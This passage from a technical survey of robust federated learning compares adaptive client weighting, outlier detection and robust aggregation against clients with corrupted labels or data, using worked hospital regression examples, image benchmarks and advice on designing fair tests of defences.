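Peng and colleagues recommend the mean if the clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or if the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between clean clients. Together with the results for clients that share a target, this suggests the following choices, provided fewer than half the clients are contaminated:

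| | Clean clients nearly agree at the solution | Clean clients disagree widely at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption has no firm limit | Use a robust rule | Use a robust rule and accept an error that more records will not remove, or limit the recorded values and reconsider the mean |
| Corruption has a firm limit | Use a robust rule if a contaminated client's error could exceed the sampling error of one client. Below that, the choice matters little | Use the mean if A is at most about ξ, and a robust rule if A is several times larger |

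The server can calculate an upper bound on A from the model and the permitted range of the data. It can't measure ξ directly because it doesn't know which clients are clean. The spread of all updates late in training is a rough guide to ξ, but contaminated clients widen that spread. Where the clients' data were uneven but overlapped, the best rule in the digit experiments depended on how many labels were wrong, so a designer with such clients has to test several rules on data like theirs.

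## Giving suspicious clients less weight

A median limits the influence of every client in the same way, even when a wide gap separates the contaminated clients from the clean ones. Wu and colleagues use such gaps in their method for networks without a server. Clients average each other's parameters as usual, but a client whose data fit the shared model badly takes smaller training steps.

### From gradient to weight

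The method works as follows:

1. The clients train together to obtain an initial estimate, which may be imprecise but must be consistent.
2. Each client computes the average gradient on its own records at that estimate and measures its length.
3. Each client sets its weight to γ_m = exp(−λ × length). Here λ is a positive tuning parameter, not the curvature or penalty that had this letter earlier.
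4. The clients train again. Each one averages the parameters it receives and then takes a step of size ηγ_m, instead of η, using its own data.
5. If necessary, the clients treat the result as a new initial estimate and return to step 2.

A clean client's expected gradient is zero at θ_0, so near θ_0 its gradient is short and its weight is close to 1. For the ten hospitals, one of which reversed the sign of y, plain averaging gives an initial estimate of 1.6. With λ = 1, a small learning rate and no sampling noise, two passes go like this:

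| | Clean hospital | Tenth hospital | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: gradient length at 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | |
| First pass: weight | 0.67 | 0.027 | 1.982 |
| Second pass: gradient length at 1.982 | 0.018 | 3.982 | |
| Second pass: weight | 0.98 | 0.019 | 1.992 |

More passes hardly help, because the tenth hospital's weight never falls below exp(−4), or 0.018. The remaining bias of 0.008 is small compared with the oracle estimator's standard error of 0.033. But with 10,000 patients per hospital, the same bias would be 2.5 standard errors, so λ has to increase with the amount of data.

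Plain averaging can provide a useful starting estimate even when it is badly biased. The clients' gradients average to zero at that estimate, so the average contaminated gradient must be (1 − ϱ)/ϱ times as long as the average clean one, whatever the fault. This ratio is 9 at ϱ = 0.1 and 2.3 at ϱ = 0.3. When the tenth hospital recorded its doses in the wrong unit, plain averaging gave 0.35. At that estimate, the tenth hospital's gradient has length 14.9, compared with 1.65 for a clean hospital, and one pass with λ = 1 brings the estimate back to 2.00.

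A poor start also lowers the clean clients' weights, which slows training. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that the clients pass messages to find the largest weight in the network, then all divide their weights by it.

### Why down-weighted clients stay in the network

A client with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing from its own data, but it still averages the parameters it receives and passes on the result. This can keep a sparse network connected.

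Suppose the ten hospitals form a circle, each receiving parameters from the next two, and hospitals 9 and 10 are contaminated. If the other hospitals stop accepting their parameters, hospital 8 receives none. Hospitals 1 to 7 still depend on hospital 8's parameters, directly or indirectly, so with a small learning rate all eight clean hospitals would end up near the estimate from hospital 8's 100 patients.

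If hospitals 9 and 10 stay in the network with weights near zero, hospital 10 passes on the average of what hospitals 1 and 2 send, and hospital 9 passes on the average of what hospitals 10 and 1 send. The circle stays closed, and all eight clean datasets count equally. Taking a median of the incoming parameters would not protect hospital 8, because both of its neighbours are contaminated. Adaptive weighting can protect it, because the method doesn't require most of a client's neighbours to be clean.

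### What it takes to match the oracle estimator

Theorem 3 of Wu and colleagues gives conditions under which the clients' final estimates differ from the oracle estimator by an amount of smaller order than 1/√N. This oracle property means that, in large samples, the method is as accurate as if the clean clients were known. It requires considerably more than the earlier conditions on the data and the network.

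The initial estimate must be accurate enough that its distance from θ_0, multiplied by λ, shrinks to zero. Otherwise, clean clients can look contaminated just because their features vary more. Suppose the initial estimate is 1.6 and λ = 3.5. A clean low-dose hospital with an average x² of 0.25 has a gradient of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.70. A clean high-dose hospital with an average x² of 4 has a gradient of length 1.6 and a weight of 0.004, although its data are the most informative about the drug. With an initial estimate of 1.99, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.87.

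The theorem requires λ ≥ C₀ log N with C₀ > 2/b_min, where b_min is the length of the shortest expected gradient of any contaminated client at θ_0. A contaminated client then has a weight below 1/N if the length of its gradient at the start is at least b_min/2. λ must also be at most of order √(n/log n), because a larger λ would make the clean clients' weights depend too much on sampling noise.

**Each client must have many more records than there are clients.** The theorem requires Mλ²/n to shrink to zero. Each client uses the same records to set its weight and to train, so the weights are slightly correlated with the noise in the gradients. This causes an error of order λ/n, which is smaller than 1/√(Mn) only if Mλ² is smaller than n. With λ = log N, ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each have Mλ² of about 1,300, well below n. A million phones with 50 records each fall far short of this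 condition.

The lower bound b_min on the size of the contaminated clients' gradients must stay above zero as the amount of data grows. The closer b_min is to zero, the larger λ has to be.

Theorem 3 also requires ϱ to shrink to zero, but only because the initial estimate comes from plain averaging. That estimate's bias is of order ϱ, and λ grows like log N, so ϱ must fall faster than 1/log N. Corollary 1 allows any sufficiently accurate initial estimate. The error of a median-based estimate can shrink as n grows even if ϱ stays at, say, 0.3, so the oracle property can hold for any fixed ϱ below one half.

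The corollary also requires the clients' initial estimates to nearly agree. Their typical disagreement, multiplied by λ + √(Nϱ), must shrink to zero. With 100 clients, 100 records each and ϱ = 0.2, the disagreement must be well below 0.02. Computing the initial estimates with a robust method can bring back the need for enough clean neighbours, which adaptive weighting was supposed to remove.

Two contaminated hospitals can together keep the estimate near a poor starting value. Suppose hospital 10 again records doses ten times too large, while hospital 9's data have a minimiser of 0.33. Hospital 10 pulls the plain average to 0.33, where hospital 9's gradient is zero, so hospital 9 gets a weight of 1. The eight clean hospitals have gradients of length 1.67 there, so with λ = 3.5 each gets a weight of 0.003. Retraining with these weights gives 0.37, and further passes never raise the estimate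 above about 0.39.

With λ = 1, the clean hospitals keep weights of 0.19, and the estimate recovers to 1.34 after one pass and 1.86 after two. If the starting estimate is instead the median of the hospitals' own estimates, which is 2, λ = 3.5 works well and gives 2.00. A large λ is therefore safe only when the starting estimate is good.

### Choosing λ by cross-validation

The theorem gives the order of λ but not a value for a particular dataset, and b_min is unknown. Wu and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. Each client sets some records aside for validation, and the network trains on the rest once for each candidate λ. Each candidate's score is the average validation loss across clients, weighted by the γ_m that the candidate produced. An unweighted average would reward models that fit the contaminated clients. Without a server, clients approximate the averages by repeatedly averaging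 with their neighbours.

The score also gets noisier as λ grows, because the client with the shortest gradient gets almost all the weight and the score then depends on that client's validation records alone. Suppose each hospital sets aside 20 patients. At θ = 2, the loss on one patient averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If nine clean hospitals share the weight equally, the score has a standard error of 0.05, but if one hospital has all the weight, the standard error is 0.16. In that case, the score has roughly a 15% chance of falling below 0.34 by luck, which would beat almost any candidate whose weight is well spread across hospitals.

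To correct for this, they add the penalty

τ / √(n_val × M_eff), where M_eff = (Σγ_m)² / Σγ_m².

Here n_val is the number of validation records per client and τ sets the strength of the penalty. M_eff is the effective number of clients, which is 9 if nine clients have equal weights and the tenth has none, and 1 if one client has all the weight. In the hospital example, putting all the weight on one hospital triples the penalty.

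Corollary 2 bounds how much worse the chosen λ can be than the best candidate. But under its conditions every candidate gives the clean clients nearly equal weights, so the problem that motivated the penalty, weights concentrated on a few clients, doesn't arise. Wu and colleagues analyse that problem separately, in a case where one candidate concentrates the weights this way and is slightly worse than the rest. Ordinary cross-validation keeps choosing that candidate with some fixed probability however much data there is, while the penalised version eventually avoids it.

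The penalty corrects for chance but not for differences between clean clients. A wrong slope hardly raises the loss on patients at a low-dose hospital, so cross-validation may miss the error if that hospital dominates the score. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests scoring all candidates with the same weights.

### Simulations with 100 clients

Wu and colleagues tested the method in the simulation used earlier to illustrate the bias, with 100 records per client and 50 features. They applied the same three corruptions (reversed outcomes, altered features or different coefficients) to up to 30% of the clients and repeated each setting 20 times. They used plain averaging to get the starting estimate.

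They compared adaptive weighting with plain training and three robust methods:

- BRIDGE takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the neighbours' parameters.
- SLBRN applies the same rules to both parameters and gradients, and uses gradient tracking.
- ClippedGossip shortens the differences between a client's parameters and its neighbours' before averaging.

Adaptive weighting had the lowest mean squared error on the clean clients. As the corrupted fraction ϱ increased, the error of every other method grew significantly. Both versions of SLBRN failed to converge when the clients formed a circle. The trimmed means trimmed the true fraction ϱ, so they were not disadvantaged by having to estimate the extent of the corruption.

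The competing robust methods did better when each client in the circle had 30 neighbours instead of 5. If contaminated clients are placed at random and ϱ = 0.2, there is about a 6% chance that at least three of a client's five neighbours are contaminated, which is enough to corrupt a median. At ϱ = 0.3 the chance is 16%. With 30 neighbours, a contaminated majority is very unlikely at either level.

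Adaptive weighting was also less sensitive to covariate shift than BRIDGE and ClippedGossip. Giving each client its own feature distribution changed the logarithm of adaptive weighting's error by at most 0.13, compared with more than 0.35 in some settings for the other two methods.

These results are good evidence for the method, but they don't test the theorem because the simulation violates several of the theorem's conditions. With λ = log N, Mλ² is about 8,500, far above n = 100. The candidates for λ ranged from 0.18 to 0.92, but the theorem would require λ to be above 2.9 for reversed outcomes and above 8.2 for different coefficients. Smaller values can work in practice because a contaminated client's weight only has to be small relative to the clean clients' weights. At θ_0 with λ = 0.92, noise alone gives a clean client a gradient of length about 0.7 and a weight of about 0.5. A client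 with reversed outcomes has an expected gradient of length 6.3, which corresponds to a weight of 0.003.

### Image experiments with 50 clients

Wu and colleagues also divided each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10, equally among 50 clients. For MNIST they trained the whole LeNet5 network. For CIFAR10 they took a network already trained on a large image collection and trained 5,130 of its parameters, the number in a final layer that sorts 512 features into ten classes. Training only that layer is softmax regression, so this experiment is closer to the convex theory.

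Contaminated clients either added heavy noise to their images or raised every label by one, with 9 becoming 0. The clients recalculated their weights whenever the learning rate fell. In the tests with false labels and only five classes per client, adaptive weighting came close to the oracle estimator in almost every setting. The competing methods lost accuracy when more clients were contaminated or when each client had fewer neighbours. ClippedGossip and SLBRN were so sensitive to the learning rate that they needed their own learning-rate schedules.

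Training took 9,000 rounds, and clients exchanged parameters in every one. In a large network, this can require a lot of communication. Combining the weights with several local steps per exchange remains future work.

### Twenty clients that look normal

Adaptive weighting works only if contaminated clients are distinguishable from the others. In the earlier example of 100 clients that each estimate a mean from 100 records, when the 20 faulty instruments read only 0.1 too high, the shift equals one standard error of a single client's average.

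Each contaminated client looks normal on its own. A cutoff that flags 5% of clean clients would flag only 5 of the 20 contaminated clients, along with about 4 of the 80 clean ones. But the contaminated clients together bias the overall mean by 0.02, which is twice its standard error, so a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 48% of the time.

The weights barely reduce the bias. With the plain mean as the starting point, gradient lengths average 0.081 on clean clients and 0.104 on contaminated ones. With λ = 0.92, the typical weight is 0.93 for clean clients and 0.91 for contaminated ones, and the bias falls from 0.020 to about 0.0198, still above the median's 0.018.

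More records per client do not solve the problem if the shift remains one local standard error, because the shift then shrinks with the standard error, as 1/√n. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a fixed b_min. The same difficulty applies to other methods, because the lower bound of Ng and colleagues on the error from contamination is also of order ϱ/√n, which is 0.02 here. If the shift stays at 0.1 while n grows to 10,000, it becomes ten local standard errors, and the faulty clients are easy to find.

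### Detecting and removing clients

Another approach is to test each client and remove those that fail. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean clients among those flagged. It calls its target clients Byzantine but models them as clients with corrupted data.

Each client splits its records at random into two halves and sends the average gradient of each half, g₁ and g₂. The server computes a robust average ĝ of the clients' g₁ values. A client's score is the product of g₁ − ĝ and g₂ − ĝ, or a weighted sum of such products if there are several parameters. A clean client's two deviations are independent noise, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A contaminated client's halves both deviate in the same direction, so its score is positive. At θ = 2, a clean hospital with 50 patients in each half typically scores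 about ±0.02, while the hospital with the reversed sign scores about 4 × 4 = 16.

Because clean scores are symmetric about zero, the number of very negative scores estimates how many clean clients have very positive ones. For a target rate α, the server uses the smallest threshold L > 0 for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −L) / (number of scores ≥ L) ≤ α.

If 20 clients score above L and one scores below −L, the estimated false discovery rate is 2/20, or 10%. The server can compute this estimate without ϱ or the exact distribution of the gradients.

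The 1 in the numerator makes the procedure unsuitable for small federations. At a target of 10%, the server must flag at least ten clients or none, so with ten hospitals it could never flag one faulty hospital without flagging the other nine.

Qian and colleagues tested the procedure with 10% of clients contaminated and a target of 10%. The clients trained a classifier on features from a network that had already learned from other images. This table shows the results for corrupted features:

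| Method | MNIST: flagged clients that were clean | MNIST: contaminated clients found | CIFAR10: flagged clients that were clean | CIFAR10: contaminated clients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI with a filtering estimator | 6.8% | 98.1% | 5.5% | 81.7% |
| Krum | 27.1% | 93.8% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| FABA | 25.2% | 96.2% | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Conventional outlier test | 88.3% | 99.9% | 54.1% | 84.6% |

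The filtering estimator is a robust average that reduces the weight of updates that cause unusually high variance in some direction. Krum and FABA look worse partly because the experimenters set them to flag 1.2 times the true number of contaminated clients, so at least a sixth of the clients they flagged were uncontaminated.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to networks without a server. The clients first train with an existing robust method. Each then scores its neighbours, disconnects from those it flags and continues training with the rest. Removing connections can unbalance the network, so each client rescales its steps to compensate. If the tests remove all the contaminated neighbours and the clean clients remain connected, training reaches a stationary point of the clean clients' average loss, even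 when that loss is not convex.

This method drops the 1 from the threshold formula, so it can flag a single client. When there are few contaminated neighbours, its theory limits the number of clean neighbours removed to 2(log M)³. For the 150 clients in the experiments, this limit is about 250, so it is useful only for much larger networks.

Detection still improved accuracy when it caught nearly all contaminated clients. On MNIST with 20% of clients holding corrupted images, the three existing robust methods reached 86.5–95.2% accuracy on clean clients, and adding detection raised this to 97.1–97.4%. Detection was less reliable with 30% of clients contaminated and images of clothing instead of digits. In one setting, the share of clean clients that caught all their contaminated neighbours fell from 99.3% to 94.3%, and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 69.0%. A contaminated client that detection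 misses keeps its full influence, whereas adaptive weighting can give a doubtful client an intermediate weight.

Both detection papers assume that all clean clients draw from the same distribution, so adaptive weighting has better theoretical support under covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues also require the clean clients to form a connected network by themselves, which they do not in the circle with two adjacent contaminated hospitals. However, their convergence theory covers non-convex losses. The experiments in these papers do not compare detection directly with adaptive weighting.

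Detection does not solve the small-shift problem either. The theory of Qian and colleagues covers only contaminated clients whose gradient error is at least of order √(log n/n). For n = 100 this is 0.21, twice the shift in the example, and the gap widens as n grows.

### Why the method needs honest clients

In adaptive weighting, each client calculates its own weight and applies it to its steps. The tenth hospital reduces its own influence because it runs the software as instructed. A Byzantine client could instead use a weight of 1, or skip training and send any vector. Its neighbours would average that vector with the others.

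A Byzantine client could also exploit the step in which clients divide by the largest weight. If it reported a weight of 1,000, every clean client would shrink its own steps a thousandfold. Rejecting weights above 1 would prevent this attack, but not false parameters or validation scores. Wu and colleagues restrict their method to noisy or poisoned data and leave arbitrary messages to future research. Proofs of correct training might prevent some of these attacks if they also covered the weight calculation, since a client's weight depends only on its committed records, the initial estimate and λ.

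In the detection methods, the server or a client's neighbours calculate the client's score, so the client cannot declare itself trustworthy. But a Byzantine client could send honest gradients during the test and attack afterwards. Zhang and colleagues test only once, and it is an open question whether repeated tests can handle clients that change their behaviour.

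## Testing a system with contaminated clients

To choose between defences, a designer can test them under conditions like those of the intended system. Such a test corrupts some clients on purpose and compares the result with training on clean data. It involves five choices:

1. The contamination fraction ϱ, including ϱ = 0, which shows what a defence costs when nothing is wrong.
2. The type of corruption, with at least one likely accident and the most harmful dataset that the input checks would accept.
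3. The split of the data across clients, which should follow real boundaries such as hospitals or scanners where possible.
4. The baselines: plain averaging with and without the corruption, the oracle estimator, and a model that each client trains alone.
5. The measure of success, such as the distance from θ_0 in a simulation, or accuracy for each class and each client.

It is easy to forget to compare the federated model with the model a client trains alone. When one of the ten hospitals reverses the sign of y, plain averaging misses the true slope by 0.4. A clean hospital's estimate from its own 100 patients has a standard error of only 0.1, so that hospital would do better to leave the federation.

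### Fractions for phones and for hospitals

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most experiments assume far too many compromised clients. From surveys and discussions among experts, they estimate that an attacker could corrupt the data on at most about 0.1% of clients in a production system of phones. Their limit for corrupted updates is about 0.01%, because the attacker has to break into the devices. The earlier work they reviewed used 20% to 50%. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Experiments on contaminated data, such as those of Wu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, commonly use 10% to 30%.

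Shejwalkar and colleagues found that plain averaging still trained accurate models at the fractions of compromised clients they consider realistic. They divided the CIFAR10 photographs among 1,000 clients. Accuracy was 86.6% without an attack and 85.1% with corrupted data on 0.1% of clients. The server picks only 25 clients per round, so a single contaminated client takes part in 2.5% of rounds. Accuracy was 82.9% with corrupted updates from 0.01% of clients, but this figure is hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

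Their measure of accuracy also makes plain averaging look better than it is, because it records the best round of training. In their handwriting experiment, 0.01% of the 34,000 clients is three or four compromised clients. The server picks 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so it has about a 92% chance of picking a compromised one. That client can send an update large enough to ruin the model, but the reported accuracy won't show the damage if the best round came earlier. The reported accuracy is realistic only if the server can test each round's model on clean data and return to an earlier one.

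Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Decoding FL Defenses*, using a language model and about 300,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. Plain averaging lost no accuracy when fewer than 2% of clients sent malicious updates, but it lost a significant amount when 20% did.

However, contamination can bias an estimate while barely changing the model's accuracy. Suppose a million phones with 50 records each fit the blood-pressure regression, and 0.1% of them reverse the sign of y. The slope is then too low by 0.004, which hardly affects any prediction but equals 28 standard errors. The estimate of 0.1% also reflects the cost of an attack, which doesn't limit accidents. A faulty app update could corrupt the data on far more phones at once.

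In a federation of ten hospitals, a single contaminated hospital makes up 10% of the clients. Every hospital takes part in every round, so every round includes the contaminated one. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a federation of 50 organisations and found that corrupted data had no effect even on plain averaging. But they corrupted the data of only a small percentage of the organisations' customers or patients, which is a much weaker fault than one hospital in ten having every record wrong. They consider corrupted updates from banks and hospitals unrealistic because contracts bind these organisations and professionals maintain their software. However, contracts and professional maintenance don't prevent an export program from reversing a sign. For ten hospitals, f = 1 is therefore the minimum worth testing, and f = 3 or 4 can represent a fault in shared software.

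### Label flipping, 2020

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, carried out an early study of corrupted labels in federated learning. They divided CIFAR10 at random among 50 clients, of which the server picked five per round and averaged their parameters. Between 2% and 50% of the clients relabelled every image of one class as another, but trained as instructed. When the contaminated clients relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dogs in the test set that the model recognised, known as the recall for that class, fell as follows:

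| ϱ | 0 | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for dogs | 69% | 66% | 61% | 44% | 20% | 0% |

At 40% contamination, the model no longer classified any dogs correctly, yet its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying them all lowers accuracy by about 7 points. The model probably offset some of this loss by labelling more cats correctly.

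Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could recover if the poisoning stopped early in training. A test of undetected faults should therefore leave the bad data in place until the last round.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image collections, with two training algorithms and with even and uneven splits of the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. They class eight of the attacks as attacks on updates and seven as data poisoning. But five of those seven also alter the training process or enlarge the updates, which a contaminated client cannot do, so only label flipping and BadNets fit the threat model of corrupted data alone. BadNets adds a small pattern to some images and changes their labels, so that the model learns to misclassify any image with that pattern.

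The table shows results for these two attacks and three attacks on updates, averaged over the defences, algorithms and splits. "Targeted errors" are the share of attacked test images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST targeted errors | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | | 71.2% | |
| Updates: random noise | 66.5% | | 50.3% | |
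| Updates: reversed gradients | 57.9% | | 54.2% | |
| Updates: Little Is Enough | 57.6% | | 70.1% | |
| Data: label flipping | 91.5% | 26.6% | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| Data: BadNets | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |

The attacks on updates mostly reduce accuracy, while the data attacks leave it nearly unchanged and cause specific errors. This is partly because both data attacks were targeted and, by default, corrupted only about a third of the images on each contaminated client. The benchmark therefore doesn't contradict the gradient-inversion experiments, in which corrupted images did reduce accuracy.

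Defences that preserve accuracy can leave the targeted errors in place. On CIFAR10, averaged over all seven attacks in the data-poisoning class, the median had an accuracy of 73.7%, against 64.2% for plain averaging. But the attackers succeeded on 54.5% of the images they targeted, only slightly fewer than the 57.9% under plain averaging. Multi-Krum cut this to 8.6%, but with one gradient step per round, its accuracy fell from 73.7% when the data were split evenly among clients to 52.0% when they were split unevenly.

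### Mistakes that annotators really make

Most tests flip labels by a fixed rule, but real errors are less regular. The benchmark *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes three kinds of label error: synthetic errors, mistakes by paid annotators, and systematic errors from collecting labels automatically, for example from the text around photographs on shopping websites.

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) studies models that outline organs and tumours in medical images. Experts often disagree about these outlines, and some miss a structure entirely. Most of the datasets contain outlines by several people, so one person's outline serves as the noisy label and a consensus as the clean one. In the last dataset, the noisy outlines come from software and the clean ones from an expert. Three to five clients trained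 together in four situations: all labels clean, half of each client's labels noisy, all labels noisy at some clients, and all labels noisy at every client.

The table shows the results of plain averaging. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and clean outlines and is 100 when they match exactly.

| Images | All clean | Half noisy on each client | Some clients wholly noisy | Wholly noisy clients | Their share of the images | All noisy |
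|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 56.4 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 2 of 4 | 29% | 49.5 |
| Retina photographs | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 2 of 3 | 74% | 86.1 |
| Prostate tissue | 32.1 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 30.6 |
| Mouse tumours | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 2 of 5 | 33% | 90.5 |
| MR scans, several annotators | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 2 of 4 | 48% | 74.8 |
| MR scans, automatic outlines | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 2 of 4 | 69% | 63.1 |

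Wholly noisy clients usually did more harm than noise spread over every client. Bujotzek and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the share of noisy images differs. In three datasets, though, wholly noisy clients did more harm even though fewer images were noisy overall. For lung CT, performance fell by 3.8 points when 29% of images were noisy, all on two clients, but did not fall when 50% were noisy, spread over all four.

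These losses are small compared with those from reversed signs. Real annotators are roughly right most of the time, and even training entirely on noisy labels lowered scores by at most 7.1 points. The four specialised methods in the study often failed to beat plain averaging, and few of the improvements were statistically significant. FedA³I, which weights clients according to how they tend to draw outlines, ranked last. On the retina photographs it scored 84.7 even with clean labels, against 93.2 for plain averaging, so noise does not explain most of its deficit there.

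The study provides little evidence about the median or other rules that need a clean majority, because half or more of the clients were contaminated in five of the six datasets in the situation with wholly noisy clients. Robust rules can also do worse than plain averaging when errors are spread widely. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) reports such a case for news articles with up to 40% wrong labels. Plain averaging had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 63.1%, compared with 63.0% for the median, 58.7% for the trimmed mean and 45.7% for Krum.

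### How a test can mislead

An attack that plain averaging also withstands is a poor test of a defence. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simple attacks and about 30% used only MNIST, whose digits are easy to classify. In their own tests with 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR10. Even a well-known attack can be weak with the wrong settings. Little Is Enough lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by only one point in the 2025 benchmark because its standard formula gave too small a disturbance. Khan and colleagues recommend tailoring attacks on updates to the defence. For contaminated clients, the equivalent is to search for the worst dataset within the permitted range of values.

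Many experiments configure the defence with the true number of bad clients, which no operator knows. Shejwalkar and colleagues do this for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Running the defence again with a wrong number shows how much it depends on having the correct one. For example, with three reversed hospitals out of ten, a trimmed mean of the hospitals' own estimates is about 1.94 if the server removes the three highest and three lowest, but about 1.0 if it removes only one from each end.

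Average accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class, as it did with the dogs. The loss can be even harder to see when the class is rare. If a disease affects 1% of test patients, a model that never predicts it loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. *FedGSCA* (2025) notes that wrong labels disproportionately harm small classes in medical data. Recall for each class reveals the problem, and accuracy for each client reveals when the model serves a hospital badly. Only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues examined evaluated clients separately.

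A defence may remove clean clients because their data are unusual. A run with no contaminated clients (ϱ = 0) shows this directly, because any client the defence excludes is clean. A test can also count such exclusions as successes. This can happen when the simulated contaminated clients differ from the clean ones only in their coefficients, as in one simulation by Wu and colleagues, because their records may be correct.

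Validation data can contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose each of the ten hospitals sets aside some patients, and the tenth has reversed the sign for those too. At the true slope of 2, the expected loss is 0.5 at nine hospitals and 8.5 at the tenth, an average of 1.30. At the biased estimate of 1.6, the average is 1.22, so choosing the model with the lower average loss would select the biased estimate. The median of the ten losses ranks the two correctly, at 0.5 for the true slope and 0.58 for the biased estimate. Another warning sign appeared in the prostate images studied by Bujotzek and colleagues, where plain averaging scored higher with half the labels noisy than with all of them clean. The pathologists disagreed so much about these images that their consensus is a doubtful standard.

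### A test matrix for the ten hospitals

In a simulation of the blood-pressure regression, the designer knows the right answer and can calculate what the simplest methods should return. The table gives these results for plain averaging and for the median of the hospitals' own estimates, with each value averaged over many repetitions. The calculations assume 100 patients per hospital and equally varied doses, except where the fault changes them.

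| Data | f | Plain averaging | Median | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | The cost of a defence: the median's standard error is 0.037, against 0.032 for plain averaging |
| No faults, but two hospitals have a true slope of 3 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.03 | Whether the defence ignores unusual patients |
| One hospital's gauge reads 5% high | 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | A fault too small to detect |
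| One hospital reverses the sign of y | 1 | 1.60 | 1.99 | An ordinary accident |
| One hospital's doses are ten times too large | 1 | 0.35 | 1.99 | A fault that increases a client's influence |
| One hospital enters x = 2, y = −10 throughout | 1 | −0.15 | 1.99 | The worst data that the entry form accepts, for plain averaging |
| Three hospitals reverse the sign of y | 3 | 0.80 | 1.94 | A fault in shared software |
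| Every hospital reverses a tenth of its records | 10 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Errors that a comparison of hospitals cannot reveal |

A designer would add a column for each defence being considered and run that defence twice, once with the correct f and once with a wrong one. Repeating each run a hundred times with new simulated patients gives each average to within about 0.004, which is precise enough to detect the median's shift of 0.014 when one hospital reverses the sign.

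Testers can then add the same faults to copies of the hospitals' real records. They don't know θ_0 for these records, so they compare the results with a model trained on the unaltered records, which may already contain errors. Checking a random sample of records at each hospital against the original measurements gives some idea of how many errors there are.
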